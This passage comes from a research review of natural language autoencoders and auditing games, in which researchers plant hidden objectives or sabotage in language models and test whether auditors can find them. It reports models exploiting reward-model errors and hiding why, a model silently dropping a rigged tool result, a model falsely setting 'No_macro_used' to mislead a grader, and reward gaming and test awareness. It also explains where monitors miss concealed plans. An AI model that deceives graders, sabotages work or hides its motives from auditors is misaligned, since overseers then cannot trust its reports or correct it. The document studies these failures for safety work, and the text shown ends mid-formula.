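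They would also print checkable and uncheckable claims in separate fields and report the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. This minimum is valid only if a verbalizer is wrong at least as often about a model's intentions as about checkable facts such as kings and months, which isn't guaranteed.

### Testing single claims

The gap between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully appeared early. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar pair of models, one that compresses an activation into 128 tokens of text and one that turns the text back into an activation. Chalnev ran 1,000 activations through both models and looked for the original nearest to each reconstruction. The nearest was the correct one 95.7 per cent of the time, and the correct one was among the nearest five 99.1 per cent of the time.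 Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the cycle works and is little evidence that the descriptions are good.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured both abilities on the same explanations, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor stood in for a human monitor. It turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the explanation whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This favours the method, because a human monitor never sees the real activation and was not trained alongside the verbalizer.

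The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, another model rewrote each explanation, changing one claim to one that the conversation did not support. In one case, the only difference was "copyright" in place of "trademark". The original won 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the result is compatible with both chance and a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

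The size of the changes explains the weak result. The reconstructor already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, and each rewrite increases that angle by a different amount:

| Text that the reconstructor reads | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| The explanation with one claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| A light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| The explanation of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

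A true account in slightly different words costs about thirty times as much as a false account in the same words.

Denamganaï's experiment assumes that the original explanation is true, which could make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93 per cent of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. If half of the edited claims were false before editing, and the reconstructor chose at random in those cases, 60 per cent overall would correspond to about 70 per cent where the original was true, still far below the perfect score on identification. The test also covers only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, and Denamganaï did not run a monitor that reads only the conversation, which might have solved the whole task.

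*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in a released Qwen autoencoder's explanations of web text by replacing each claim, one at a time, with a false alternative. The full explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse (1.6 to 4.2 per cent, depending on the threshold). Paraphrasing an explanation left the score mostly intact, while masking its content words destroyed it, so the score depends on the general sense of the text.

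Claims among the 98 per cent can still be true, since a true claim may have no effect on the reconstruction. The method also misses real effects, as a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. A very rough correction for this would raise the figure from 2 to about 7 or 8 per cent. Even then, a good reconstruction is almost no evidence that a particular name or date is correct.

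Dingeto also found a likely reason, which is that much of the detail was probably missing from the activation at that token. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from activations, recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. A verbalizer trained on summaries full of examples and quotations will still produce such details even when the activation doesn't contain them. When the verbalizer was rewarded directly for claims that affected the reconstruction, it learned to raise the reward by merging and repackaging its sentences, but it did no better on the independent check of single claims.

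The warm-up summaries can even lead an autoencoder to give implausible explanations. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) altered Claude's guesses before training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. The trained autoencoders partly resisted picking up irrelevant statements or a prevailing mood from the guesses. But one whose warm-up consisted entirely of implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, while 99.3 per cent of its own statements were implausible. An auditor could not have told the two apart by accuracy alone. This is the clearest evidence that the normal autoencoder's sensible explanations come largely from Opus 4.5's guesses, and that a mistaken idea in those guesses about how language models think could persist through training.

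### Codes that only the pair understands

A false claim can also carry information. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "green door" when the door in a story is red, and the reconstructor, trained alongside it, learns to read "green" as red. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the text would mislead human readers.

Dingeto found conventions like this in small experiments with stories and marketplace listings built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known exactly. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. Some of the wording was false, yet changing it made the reconstruction worse. To confirm that the convention was private to the verbalizer and its reconstructor, Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of claims in the coded positions that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53 and 89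 per cent to between 8 and 23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect. In the marketplace setting, one code used a template position whose content the subject model had not yet read, so the sentence could not have reported anything in the activation.

Anthropic's team found little sign of hidden messages, and Denamganaï also found that a meaning-preserving rewrite by an outside model did little damage. The typical loss was 2.1 per cent of the distance to another conversation's explanation, though one rewrite in twenty lost more than 25 per cent. These tests would catch a code that depends on unusual phrasing or word order. They could miss the green door, because a faithful paraphrase or a French translation keeps the door green. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test. Nobody has reported doing this for the Claude autoencoders, and it would be expensive, since a new reconstructor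 has to learn the subject's activations without learning from the verbalizer it will test.

It is unclear how often such codes arise at full scale. Templates have a few fixed words that can be repurposed, whereas an autoencoder for a commercial model starts with much richer English and is penalized for departing from it. Dingeto's results on real text are mixed. The main problem with the released Qwen autoencoder was missing detail, but in a pair trained on the small Pythia-160M model, 48 per cent of the stated words affected the reconstruction and only 6 per cent were true of the text.

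### Rewarding explanations for more than the average

One response is to change the reward. Lek and colleagues point out that the standard reward sometimes gives no credit for true information. Suppose there are four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left average to zero, as do all four. The expected squared error of the reconstructor's best single guess is therefore the same with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the options.

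Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation with the help of the explanation. Suppose the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without the explanation, the reconstructor has to hedge between the two. With "horizontal", it can exclude up and choose right. The verbalizer's reward is higher the smaller the remaining error, added up over many noise levels:

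reward = −½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ] dλ

Here ε is the noise the researchers added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it from the noisy copy and the explanation, and λ measures how much of the activation is visible through the noise. The reconstructor can recover the activation from a nearly clean copy without any explanation, and it again predicts an average when the copy is nearly pure noise, so most of the useful feedback comes from the noise levels in between.

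The table compares the methods. "Unsupported claims" includes claims that the text contradicts. In the continuation test, the judge must pick the real next 32 tokens from ten options.

| Subject | Training | Text classification | Continuation | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard recipe, rerun | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
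| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard recipe, rerun | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard recipe, rerun | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept nearly all the useful information and cut unsupported claims by 8 to 17 points compared with the reruns. On a test of predicting whether the subject would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly worse than the reruns for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Most claims were still unsupported in every case. The new reward mainly prevented the rate of unsupported claims from rising during training, and the high rate already present after the warm-up remained.

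The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The example with four directions shows that the old reward can overlook true information, but not why the new one should discourage false information. Lek and colleagues accept that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording that helps the reconstructor. They also caution that the comparison relied on automated judges, and that they can't credit the improvement to the new reward alone because the models were run differently.

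### Training the subject to be readable

Dingeto's remedy leaves the verbalizer alone and changes the subject model. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the subject's layers while the subject is still training. Each classifier has to predict some content that the developer has chosen, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text. The subject then minimises

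total loss = language loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. The subject learns to keep the chosen content where a simple probe can find it. Dingeto then discards the training classifiers and tests with newly trained probes, in case the subject and the original classifiers had developed a convention of their own.

In the template experiments, the new probes recovered all of the chosen content, and language performance barely declined. New verbalizers trained on these subjects stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The gains were smaller on Pythia-160M, a model trained on real text. A new verbalizer's words were true 44 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent without RECAP, and false wording that still affected the reconstruction became less common but did not disappear. Probes recovered the chosen content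 much better than the verbalizer stated it.

An auditor could therefore use the probes to check the verbalizer. Dingeto measured how well this works using AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without. Dingeto then simulated someone falsifying the reports by replacing a true word in an honest explanation with a false one, choosing the replacement that kept the reconstruction score highest. This avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty a lie would otherwise incur. The probe still had an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but only 0.51 on the ordinary one.

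Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a verbalizer might report honestly even when its subject would not, because its reward depends on capturing the whole activation. The reward does push the verbalizer to include what matters most for the reconstruction. But if a carefully chosen lie lowers the score as little as it did in the simulation, the reward gives weak protection against a verbalizer, itself a copy of the subject, that has some reason to distort a particular detail. None of these experiments found a verbalizer doing this on its own.

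RECAP works only for content that the developer has named in advance. On other words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. A developer can't add RECAP to a finished model, and the readability fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless that training also uses the classifiers. The largest model tested had 160 million parameters, and most experiments ran only once. The probes show what an activation stores, which may differ from what the subject model uses, since replacing the chosen content barely changed its behaviour. To watch for a concealed plan, a developer would have to know what the plan was about before training began and have examples of it to train the classifier.

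## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

A developer can only be sure that an auditor has found a model's hidden plan if the developer already knows what the plan is. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, an exercise they call an auditing game. One team fine-tunes the model, checks that it shows the behaviour, and usually trains the model not to admit to it. The auditors investigate with an agreed set of tools and submit a report, which a grader compares with what the first team planted.

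Ordinary neurons and features have no known correct explanation, so researchers rely on explanation scores and reconstruction instead. In an auditing game, the right answer is set before the audit begins, so an explainer can't do well just by choosing words that a related model interprets easily. The game also tests more than the ability to explain, because the auditor has to decide where to look and what the evidence means.

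### Human auditors and a model that exploited its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game built around reward models. Developers often train a chatbot on scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned to imitate human judgements. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model was acting to get a high score.

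Four teams of researchers investigated the model. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to name its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until they found one for reward-model errors, which led them to the documents that exposed the planted behaviour. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, turned up those documents just as well. This weakened the initial impression that the method could extract knowledge the model was hiding.

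SAEs did better than searching the training data when the auditor started from the odd behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only recipes. The features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Only one team was denied the data, so its failure could be due to its members as much as to its lack of access.

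### Agents as auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent starts each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and compare tools. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on three auditing agents. The first played the reward-model game with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When an outer process ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42 per cent.

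That is about the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ = 0.43

If the process ran many more than four copies, either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step missed some correct findings. Both figures may also overstate the agent's performance, because the researchers had used this game while improving the agent.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher named. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged. The three figures measure performance on different tasks, and finding an unnamed cause is much harder than testing for a named behaviour.

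These games mostly don't test for false alarms, since every model the auditors see has a fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included models without a fault. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, training three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor worked from about 2,100 transcripts generated by Petri, an automated auditing agent. He identified all five models correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each of the other two.

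Petri's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, including some open statements of intent, but the software lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. All five models behaved somewhat oddly, which hid the difference between the saboteurs and the harmless models. The researchers note that the scores alone would have been enough if the harmless models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5.

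### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing a tool on one model with a planted behaviour can't show whether the tool works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. All are based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play an invented assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most answers, while others need a trigger. One model is uncritical only towards Anthropic researchers, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

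Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on example conversations, written by a version of Claude Sonnet playing PRISM-4, and others on 40,000 fictional documents describing how PRISM-4 behaves. The models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained every model against admitting its behaviour, using two methods. The milder method used only examples of good concealment. The stronger one, KTO, also penalised the original admissions and cut the rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

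The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the subject model, usually with one extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A language model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model for each tool, the averages are fairly reliable.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
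| Having the subject write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the subject's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the subject towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning that they use only the subject's text. The white-box tools read or alter activations, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the subject. After the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone, and made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. After KTO, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones.

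One possible reason for the drop after KTO is that the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training. But black-box tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO. No tool beat chat alone on this group by more than 2.1 points. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on this group and 51.3 per cent on the easiest.

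White-box tools sometimes helped uncover the planted behaviour. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users bring up specific laws. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, SAE features in 8, and an Activation Oracle in 14, while two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. Having that model write the user's messages exposed the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it kept inventing users from Anthropic.

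The agent often failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. Steering towards honesty made subjects admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. White-box tools may have done poorly partly because the investigator was Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. A more capable one might get more out of the same SAE features. Black-box tools may also not work as well on every kind of fault. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

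### Natural language autoencoders in the reward-model game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the reward-model game to test their autoencoders. The subject was again a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the published game, which a newer agent could have solved from memory. A report succeeded if it established that the subject knew its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model errors.

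In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the subject model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the explanations of the model's activations. Some of these described a known reward-model bias, and some named the invented University of Oxford study that the planted documents had used to present the reward model's errors.

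The autoencoder raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It added nothing for agents that could search only the pretraining text, which included the planted documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost at once. These agents did better than the ones with all the data. Sonnet seemed to assume that faults come from the later stages of training, and it mostly searched the data from those stages when it could.

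SAEs did not reliably help agents in any condition. Earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one that wasn't. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the autoencoder on general text. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The autoencoder supplied that idea, but it did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

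The result is encouraging, but three choices made it easier to get. First, the researchers took activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An autoencoder trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through the model, often revealed particular biases but never their common cause. An auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose.

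The researchers also changed the grading rules, because the earlier grader had given too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. They added a clause to credit this evidence and adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The change seems fair, but it helps reports that rely on the autoencoder more than it helps most others.

The most important design choice for a same-family explainer was to start the verbalizer as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already encoded the content of the false documents. When it mentioned reward-model bias, that idea may have been in the activation, or the activation may have encoded only a recipe and the verbalizer supplied the rest from its training. The auditor gets the right answer either way, but in the second case the explanation is weak evidence about what the planted model represented at that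 moment. The researchers could distinguish the two cases by training an autoencoder on ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, and running it on the planted model's activations. They report that autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so the experiment looks feasible.

Even at a 15 per cent success rate, about six in seven reports miss the root cause. The grader in the game uses an answer key to identify the correct reports, but a real auditor would have to identify them without one.

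### Tasks with known answers and longer training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tasks whose answers researchers can establish without planting a behaviour. The model studied was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the verbalizer and reconstructor both began as copies of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the warm-up. A judge, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, read the explanations, and there was no investigating agent.

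Three of the tasks involve a fact about a text's author that Qwen can't reliably report, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Under nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the verbalizer's explanations than from the text. The activations therefore held more information about the author than Qwen would or could report when asked. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. For this kind of information, an auditor may do better with a strong outside model that has no access to activations than with a copy of the subject model.

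In another task, a judge has to work out from an explanation of one activation whether a misleading mark caused Qwen to get a multiple-choice question wrong. Qwen sees 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Removing the mark and asking again shows whether it caused the error. A third kind of task gives Qwen a clerical job with a broken tool and keeps the cases where it makes up the result without saying so. Explanations sometimes mentioned "mock" or "fake" records, signs the judge saw in only about 1 per cent of honest transcripts. The only planted behaviour in the set is the secret word in 20 published versions of Qwen trained to play Taboo.

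All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that they went different ways, although the reconstruction reward kept improving up to the end at round 500:

| Task | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| Secret word; concept added by steering | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether the mark caused the error; age of a blog's author | Hardly changed |
| Method used to solve a maths problem; period in which a book was written | Declined |

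Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to an auditor may add little to the reconstruction, and that further training replaces it with whatever adds more, such as text copied from the input. For example, the longest copied passages averaged 11.2 tokens in a variant of their autoencoder that read activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full autoencoder reached about 0.8, so most of its score can be achieved without describing the model's internal state.

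They suggest that the scores may be flat because the information is not in the activations. The question about the marked option is about what Qwen would have done in a different situation, and they cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of prompt edits.

Bazzani and Mossing also built an improved verbalizer that reads 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted mixture of earlier activations. In a short final phase of training, Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The improved version did better than the original on most tasks. For six of the secret words, the original had found the word more often in an early layer than in the layer it was trained on. The same problem of choosing a layer arose in the reward-model game, and reading many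 layers at once reduces it. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the explanations vague enough to avoid being wrong.

### Who investigated whom

The games vary a good deal in how closely the auditor was related to the subject.

| Game | Investigator | Subject | Who or what decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models, human teams | Four teams of researchers | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | The team that trained it |
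| Reward models, first agents | Anthropic's investigator agent | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | An automated grader |
| Saboteurs | A person working with Petri | Variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The list of saboteurs |
| AuditBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Variants of Llama 3.3 70B | A language model |
| Reward models, autoencoder | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading a copy of the subject | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
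| Tasks with known answers | A copy of the subject | Qwen3-8B | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8 |

Claude models fill every role in the fifth row. Using the same model family matters less for grading than it did for explanation scores, because Opus only has to decide whether a report matches an answer people wrote beforehand. All six audits come largely from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so outsiders have had little part in designing them.

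The main comparisons in these studies are between tools, training methods and versions of the autoencoder. None changes the investigator's family while keeping the subject, tools and grader fixed. Comparing the first agents' 13 per cent with the later agents' 12 to 15 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of family either, because the agent, the software around it and the grading rules all changed.

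AuditBench would suit the experiment well, since its models are public and the researchers made a second set from Qwen. Let S(i, s) be the success rate of an investigator from family i on a subject from family s. The advantage of being related is then

½ [S(Llama, Llama) + S(Qwen, Qwen) − S(Llama, Qwen) − S(Qwen, Llama)]

If the four rates were 40, 30, 34 and 28 per cent, the advantage would be (40 − 30) − (34 − 28) = 4 points. Llama might be the better investigator and its variants might be easier to audit, but neither effect would change this figure.

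### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault is probably easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of what a model represents. The training data may also describe the fault, as it did in the reward-model game, whereas a natural fault might come from many scattered examples, none of which clearly points to it. Auditors in most games know there is something to find, but auditors of real models rarely do. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to teach their saboteurs to hide, and the saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

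Training a model to conceal a planted fault can also make that fault harder to find than a natural one, which the model might not have been trained to conceal. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending only on the training method, and nobody knows which method best resembles the way real faults develop. The researchers therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model.

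The games are least informative about the concerns specific to same-family auditors. Fine-tuning puts the fault only in the subject, so the investigator, Sonnet 4.6, had no habit of adding chocolate to recipes and no reason to think it normal. If two Claude models picked up the same fault from shared training, the one investigating might well see nothing odd. An agent also has nothing to gain by protecting an invented assistant made from Llama, so a good result there doesn't rule out partiality towards a model from its own family.

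The autoencoder in the reward-model game is a partial exception. Its verbalizer began as a copy of a model that had learned to hide its motive, yet it still named the motive. This suggests that this kind of concealment doesn't carry over from answering users to describing activations. But the subject had learned only to hide the motive when users asked, so a model with a general disposition to hide something could behave differently. Researchers could test for shared blind spots by planting the same fault in the investigator and comparing its success rate with that of an unmodified copy.

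The success rates also affect how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. If a model has a serious fault with probability q before the audit, and the audit finds such faults at rate s without false alarms, the probability that a fault remains after a clean result is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is 10 per cent, the best tool in AuditBench (s = 0.58) would lower the probability to 4.5 per cent. At the average rate for the hardest group of models (s = 0.222), it would fall only to 8 per cent. The drop would be even smaller if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

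## Use in developers' audits of their own models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a developer publishes with a release) describes an alignment assessment that covered sabotage, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers noticed several odd behaviours in the model and used natural language autoencoders to look for the causes. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so there were no known causes to compare the explanations with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked what the explanations suggested by changing prompts, searching the training data and using other interpretability tools. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on those checks. The published cases are also ones where the explanations were useful, so they don't show how often an explanation misled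 the researchers.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user wrote entirely in English, mentioned vodka, and got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have been the cause. Explanations of the model's internals at earlier tokens already described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

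They then looked at five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and almost never named other foreign languages. A verbalizer that was inventing languages would not have named the right one in all five conversations.

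Because the idea appeared so early and on such slight cues, the team suspected that the training data contained foreign prompts translated into English with their answers left in the original language. They searched and found such examples. Their existence is the best-supported finding of the audit, since anyone with access to the data can read them without help from a model. To show that the examples caused the behaviour, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without them.

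The verbalizer's description of the user is less certain. The model may have represented the user as a Russian speaker, or it may only have learned that certain cues go with Russian answers. As in the reward-model game, the verbalizer could also have drawn the description from its own weights. Anthropic usually starts its verbalizers from Claude models that have already been through supervised fine-tuning, the training stage that contained the faulty examples.

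Researchers also traced a second case to the training data. Opus 4.6 would work out that the answer to a problem was 24, write 48, notice the error and write 48 again. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mislabelled maths problems, so the explanations helped less than in the language case, where the hypothesis came from the explanations.

### A correct answer and a rigged tool

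Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one example, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the model's instructions, the user couldn't see tool outputs and the model had to report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

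According to the explanations, the model worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that number when it answered. The explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first claim with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the question, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. This confirmation is useful because a verbalizer's input is one activation at a time, so its explanations of how information moves between tokens are only guesses, whereas the graphs estimate that movement.

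The second claim, that the model had no plan to deceive, matters more for a decision about release, and the graphs don't help with it. The evidence for it is that deception doesn't appear in the explanations at earlier tokens. But in another of the team's tests, Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and that suspicion didn't appear in the explanations at neighbouring tokens. Explanations can therefore easily miss a plan that the model hasn't written down.

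### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Its written output contained no reasoning about this. The explanations described the model thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

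The script alone establishes that the statement was false. The intention comes only from the verbalizer, and there is a duller possibility, that the model had picked up a habit of declaring compliance with whatever the instructions asked for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this kind of reasoning further, but in Opus 4.6 and on a toy problem. The user asks for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones:

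reward(x) = 0.2 if x is even, and 0 otherwise

Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This comparison shows that the formula changed the answer, without using interpretability. The explanations also indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded, suspected an alignment test, and was still weighing odd against even.

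To test the part about the reward, the researchers repeated the procedure from the rabbit experiment, but edited the explanation at the end of the formula to say that even numbers were "penalised". Steering with the resulting difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This is better evidence than the poem experiment gave, because the edit there contained the word "mouse" and may have just made that word more likely. Here the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the change in answers must have come through something the model had inferred from the reward.

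However, the result is fragile. The model's preference for even numbers changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. They also took the steering direction from the autoencoder under test, although they observed the change in the subject model's answers independently of it. The experiment used a different model from the one with the macro. The result makes it more plausible that explanations can detect reasoning about rewards, but it doesn't establish what Mythos Preview was trying to do.

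### Does the model recognise a test?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its internals included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model did recognise the scenario as artificial, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act with a real engineer.

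Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that ought to strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and an automated grader decided whether each one referred to a test. They marked the transcript as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

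| Change | Effect on awareness in the explanations |
|---|---|
| Transcripts from tests instead of real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% (2 of 50) for internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from a "this is a test" direction | Rose or fell as predicted on all six tests |
| Rewriting prompts to resemble ordinary requests | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within noise |

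On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model's own text never mentioned being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives figures of 26 per cent for transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If a share p of the explanations mention a test, scattered at random, the chance that at least one of n does so is

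1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

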